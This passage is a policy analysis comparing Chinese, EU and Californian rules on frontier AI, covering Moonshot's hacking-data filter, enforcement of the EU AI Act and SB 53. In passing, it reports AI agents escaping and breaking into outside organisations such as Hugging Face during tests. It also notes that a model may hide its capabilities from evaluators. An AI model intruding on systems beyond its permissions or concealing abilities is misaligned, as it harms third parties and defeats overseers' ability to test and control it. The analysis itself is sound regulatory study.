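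TC260's framework may have influenced Moonshot, since earlier versions already advised developers to keep sensitive data about weapons out of training. Version 3.0 came late for a model due in October. GB/T 45654 has no hacking test, and the list of AI projects that need a second ethics review does not mention cyberattacks, so neither would have led Moonshot to take this precaution.

The July tests and the August escape fit the timing best. They embarrassed the company on this subject and left it about two to three months to act. But timing is weak evidence, and the company's engineers may instead have been worried about what they were about to publish. Moonshot's statement gives an aim but does not cite any rule, standard or outside critic as the reason.

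### The missing comparison

No study has compared similar developers with and without China's standards, ethics review and certification to find out whether these measures make developers safer. Such a comparison would be hard to make because all the leading Chinese developers face the same filing system and standards. The 2026 ethics pilot might have provided one, since it covered only some regions, but most of the leading developers have their headquarters in those regions.

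Comparing Chinese companies with American ones does not solve the problem either. They differ in their access to chips, their customers, their reliance on open weights and the laws they face, so any of these could explain a difference in safety.

Comparing one model's answers across languages is more promising. An earlier CAISI test found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, now two generations old, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The company, engineers and weights were the same in every language. That is what one would expect if filing shaped the model, because Chinese regulators care most about answers to the Chinese public. But Chinese text on the internet is itself censored, so a model trained on it may learn the same omissions. A researcher could separate the two causes by checking whether the Chinese answers changed just before the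 company filed.

The table lists what would favour each explanation when a developer becomes more careful, and what evidence there is so far.

| Possible cause | What would favour it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and GB/T 45654 | The change affects what the filing tests, mainly in Chinese, and comes shortly before filing | Fits the political answers of Kimi K2 Thinking; does not fit Moonshot's filter |
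| TC260's framework or ethics review | Several developers adopt the same test or limit soon after a document appears, or committee records show that reviewers asked for it | Moonshot's method resembles TC260's advice on weapons data, but no committee records are public |
| Reputation | The change follows public criticism and deals with the same fault | Fits the timing of Moonshot's filter; Chinese grades in the safety index have not risen |
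| Customers | The change appears first in products for cautious buyers, such as banks, or in their contracts | Little for frontier risk |
| Foreign rules | The change comes close to a legal deadline abroad and is strongest in the markets affected | No clear case among Chinese developers |

The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades to create "reputational pressure", which it hopes will change what developers do. The Chinese companies' grades suggest that this pressure has so far been too weak, or that the companies care more about their standing with Chinese officials than with foreign experts.

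Customers seem to put little pressure on developers to make frontier models safer. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American businesses adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It does not list safety as a reason. The report came too late to influence K3.1 Pro, but the committee recommends that the United States keep better track of where Chinese models are running, which could make foreign buyers more demanding.

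Later open releases will help distinguish between these causes. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all start removing hacking data after China's export controls become final, without having suffered an embarrassment like Moonshot's, regulation would be the more likely cause. If Moonshot remains the only one, its own history probably matters more. If Moonshot drops the filter after losing customers to a rival's unfiltered model, the precaution will have depended on its commercial cost.

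## Would binding rules do better?

Binding rules reduce frontier risk only if they address it. China has several binding AI rules, backed by inspectors and punishments, but none gives developers a duty specific to frontier risk. The European Union and California impose such duties, but neither has set a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back.

### China's binding rules

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services matter most to model developers. The CAC and six other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, protect users' personal information and handle complaints. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the regulator. Article 17 requires the security assessment and filing, and Article 19 lets officials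 inspect a provider and ask about its training data and algorithms.

Article 21 leaves most penalties to other laws. Where those laws do not cover a breach, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. Suspension would be useful against a dangerous model, but the measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

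GB 45438-2025 is a mandatory national standard for labelling AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with binding measures from the CAC and three other agencies. It requires both visible and hidden labels. Visible labels show people that content is AI-generated, and on an image the lettering must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side in height. Hidden labels are data inside the file that mark it as AI-generated and identify the provider. Online platforms must check for hidden labels and warn users when they find one.

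The labels may help against fraud and disinformation, but a correctly labelled answer can still contain working attack code.

The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026, ranks above both. In Cowhig's translation, Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". These tasks all belong to the state, so a developer cannot breach the article. The amendment also raised fines for network security failures to as much as 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. An AI company could face such a fine if poor security on its own network led to a disaster, but the fine would come after the harm.

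Enforcement has followed the same priorities as the rules. In June 2025 the CAC reported that, in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content. Its targets included apps that undress people in photographs, voice cloning without consent, missing labels and services that had not filed. These are real harms, and the campaign shows that the CAC can act on a large scale when it chooses to. It does not show whether the CAC would stop a leading company from releasing a model that is good at hacking.

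### The long wait for an AI law

The State Council planned in both 2023 and 2024 to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. It did not submit one, and its 2025 legislative plan replaced the item with a general reference to legislative work on AI.

Officials returned to the idea in 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the justice minister, He Rong, promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Wang also spoke of separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and of safety standards and ethical norms that would cover an AI system's whole life cycle.

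This promise is stronger than the one in 2025, but it came without a text or a date, and China still has no national AI law. Scholars at Zhejiang University published their own proposal in October, adding to the three earlier model laws.

A comprehensive law might also contain little about frontier risk. Wang's commission is mainly concerned with economic development. In their China Daily interview, the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin rank the circulation of data, algorithms and computing power as the top priority for the next three to five years. They also want "clear safety red lines", but name none. A specific duty in the draft would therefore be a better sign that the law will fix the gaps in the standards than quick passage would be.

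### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. Under Article 55, the provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it;
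- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the risks, as the Commission summarizes them, include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. No binding Chinese rule has a comparable list.

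Article 55 is short, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with it. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes its own framework, defining levels of risk and deciding which are acceptable. The framework must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company then tests each model against the framework and sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, by the time it releases the model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the legal duty. The first signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but no Chinese developer.

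The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). It can also have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed parts of the Act on high-risk uses of AI, but not these duties.

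The AI Office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which draws on his experience representing providers. Those with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

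The first hard case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests went to leading providers around the world. She named no companies, so Chinese developers may also have received them.

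The case may also expose a large gap in the Act, which does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this puts the two incidents outside its scope. If they are right, the Act, like China's filing system, does not cover models that are still inside the company. The Commission could reply that the developer of a released model must manage risk throughout the model's life, but that argument is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company can use yet.

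So far, most of the evidence of changed conduct concerns paperwork. Companies have answered questions, and Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act about the Hugging Face intrusion. But according to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the post. There appears to be no public case yet of a developer delaying a model or adding a safeguard because of an AI Office order.

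It is early to expect the EU AI Act to have influenced Chinese developers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Future of Life Institute's poor grades for Chinese developers are also based on evidence from before the Commission could fine anyone, so they cannot show that the Act has failed to influence those companies.

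### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI.

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses and what it will do when a model reaches them. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

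*Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, explains that a developer must follow the framework it publishes and that the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state does not approve the framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding without requiring legislators to design the tests. A Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments and never published a policy would break SB 53 if it met the law's size thresholds and California had jurisdiction over it.

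The weakness is that the developer writes its own framework, so it can make the text vague or lenient and has an advantage in arguments about what it means. It can also change the text if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated a high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, arguing that its framework called for the extra safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods.

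The Hugging Face intrusion exposed another gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report. An analysis by the California State Assembly helps to explain why. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Nobody died or was injured when the agents broke into Hugging Face, so the main reporting duty did not cover the intrusion, even though it was a near miss with obvious relevance to loss of control.

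OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request is a change in position, not in conduct, and OpenAI made it while under investigation. The company may also benefit if smaller rivals have to meet the same requirements.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges deceptive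 safety claims. SB 53 was written for frontier developers, but the much older legal grounds of public nuisance and deception may prove more useful against them.

### Federal power without a settled rule

The US federal government has no frontier AI statute and, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, has actively opposed state attempts to regulate. Yet in 2026 it acted more forcefully than either Brussels or Sacramento. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6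 at the government's request.

These actions show that a government can stop a release within days if it has a strong enough legal power. But a developer cannot prepare for a test that nobody has published, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are responding to danger, politics or commercial interests. A later administration could also decline to use the power.

### One model in three systems

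Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. In the company's own tests, the model breaks into a simulated business network without human help. The company has annual revenue of $200 million and runs no chatbot. It plans to publish the weights on a website that people anywhere can use.

In China, the company does not have to file, because it offers no service to the public. Its ethics committee may review the project, but the official list of activities that need expert re-examination does not mention cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Law bans supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, but it probably does not cover a general-purpose model, which has many lawful uses. The export controls proposed in October might require a licence once they are final. If the company adds a Chinese chatbot, it must file, and the CAC can then hold up the service,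 but the tests would cover forbidden content rather than hacking.

**The European Union.** The model is five times over the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. Publishing the weights for Europeans to download puts the model on the EU market. The Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not models with systemic risk. The company therefore needs a representative in the EU, must test the model for dangerous abilities and must reduce the risks. It does not need permission to publish. If the AI Office later orders the company to withdraw the model, downloaded copies will remain in circulation.

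The fine could be large for a firm of this size. Three per cent of its turnover is only $6 million, so the higher, fixed maximum of €15 million applies. But the fine would be difficult to collect from a company with no European assets.

The model's training compute is half of California's threshold, so SB 53 does not apply. If the company had used 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have to publish a short transparency report and report critical incidents, but its revenue would still be too low for it to need a framework. A cheap model that is good at hacking fits a case the California Legislature anticipated in *California SB 53* (2025), where it acknowledged that smaller developers and models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

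The table compares the main binding duties in each system.

| | China: generative AI measures | EU: AI Act, Article 55 | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A public service in China that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations; main duties also need revenue above $500 million |
| **Evidence demanded** | Security assessment, in practice based on GB/T 45654 | Model evaluations, risk assessment and incident reports | Published framework, a report for each model and incident reports |
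| **Who checks** | CAC and its local offices | AI Office | Attorney general; the state emergency office receives reports |
| **Power to stop release** | Yes for services, through filing or suspension; none specific to weights | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None in SB 53 |
| **Penalty** | Orders, suspension and penalties under other laws | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
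| **Public disclosure** | Lists of filed services, but not test results | Summary of training content; most safety documents go to the AI Office | Framework and model reports; incident reports stay confidential |
| **Does it cover the example?** | No, unless the company adds a service | Yes | No |

China has the strictest pre-release control, but it applies to services offered to the public. The EU imposes the right duty on the right models, but mostly acts after release. California gives the public the most information about how developers manage risk, but has the least power to stop them.

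### Paperwork and skipped tests

Both Western laws have the measurement problem that critics of early legislation raise. A company can hire lawyers to write a long framework, run a few easy tests and report that the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator with a small technical staff may then check only that every document is present, because it cannot check whether the conclusions are right. In that case, the law would have created compliance work without making the model safer.

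The opposite danger is that companies skip good tests when the results might cost them money. Chinese developers are free to ignore the Shanghai framework's red lines, and the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments faced no penalty for missing their deadline.

The second problem looks more serious at present. Tests for hacking are now useful. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 could measure how far it got through a simulated attack and compare it with other models. A law requiring developers to run such tests before release would already produce valuable information. The first problem is more serious for biological weapons, where testers cannot safely run the whole attack, and for deception, where a model may hide what it can do.

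Paperwork can also have some value, because a framework that a company has to publish lets employees, journalists and courts check the company's conduct against it, as the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable case for starting with transparency, especially if governments do not yet know which tests work, but it is a weak reason to stop there, because a company required to publish its standard can still set a low one.

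A legal duty may not slow every developer down. Regulators may hesitate to punish a national champion, and a developer that can't release a model in Europe can still publish it elsewhere. If it releases the weights openly in even one permissive country, people in other countries can download them.

### Joining duty and method

A law can set the duty and leave the method to standards. The EU does this with Article 55 and the code of practice, and California does it with a company's own framework. In China, binding measures set out who must label content, and GB 45438-2025 specifies how. The CAC published drafts of both in September 2024, and both took effect within a year. Labels were an easy subject, but this shows that Chinese agencies can produce a legal duty and a technical standard together.

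China's standards include numerical pass marks, such as those in GB/T 45654, which the European and Californian systems lack. The EU's code and SB 53 cover much graver risks but let each developer choose its own threshold. A rule that set numerical pass marks for the risks in the EU's code would be stricter than anything now in force.

A developer can satisfy a loosely worded testing duty with a weak test. Suppose a model can complete an attack on a simulated network in one out of ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did. A developer that tries three times has a 73% chance of seeing no success (0.9^3 ≈ 0.73) and could honestly report that the model failed. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 4%. Legislators are unlikely to write the number of attempts into a statute, and should not, because the right number will change. A standards committee can set the number and revise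 it every year.

China would not need to wait for a comprehensive AI law, because the State Council could create the duty in an administrative regulation. A regulation could:

1. cover any model that passes a capability threshold, whatever its developer plans to do with it;
2. require tests before the developer publishes weights or uses the model widely inside the company;
3. let the regulator choose the tester, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient one; and
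4. allow the regulator to forbid release, with a fine large enough to matter.

A standard would then define the threshold and the tests. The regulator would probably still need a rough first filter, such as computing power, to find out who has reached the threshold. That filter should be low, because one set at 10^26 operations would have missed the dangerous model in the example.

If the regulation always refers to the latest edition of the standard, the standards committee can change companies' legal duties without going back to the State Council. Developers sit on these committees, so they could weaken the rule in a technical revision that few outsiders would notice. Naming a fixed edition would prevent this, but the tests would soon be out of date. A sensible compromise would be for the regulator to adopt each new edition publicly and explain why any threshold has become easier to pass.

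Flexible standards would also lose some of their appeal once they carried penalties. Alibaba or DeepSeek may help write a demanding test if failing it has no consequences, but argue for an easier one if failure blocks a release. The drafting group would then need independent scientists and government testers as voting members, and the regulator would need enough staff to repeat the tests.

Because no regulator can recall open weights, a combined rule would have to require both the test and the regulator's decision on it before the weights are uploaded.
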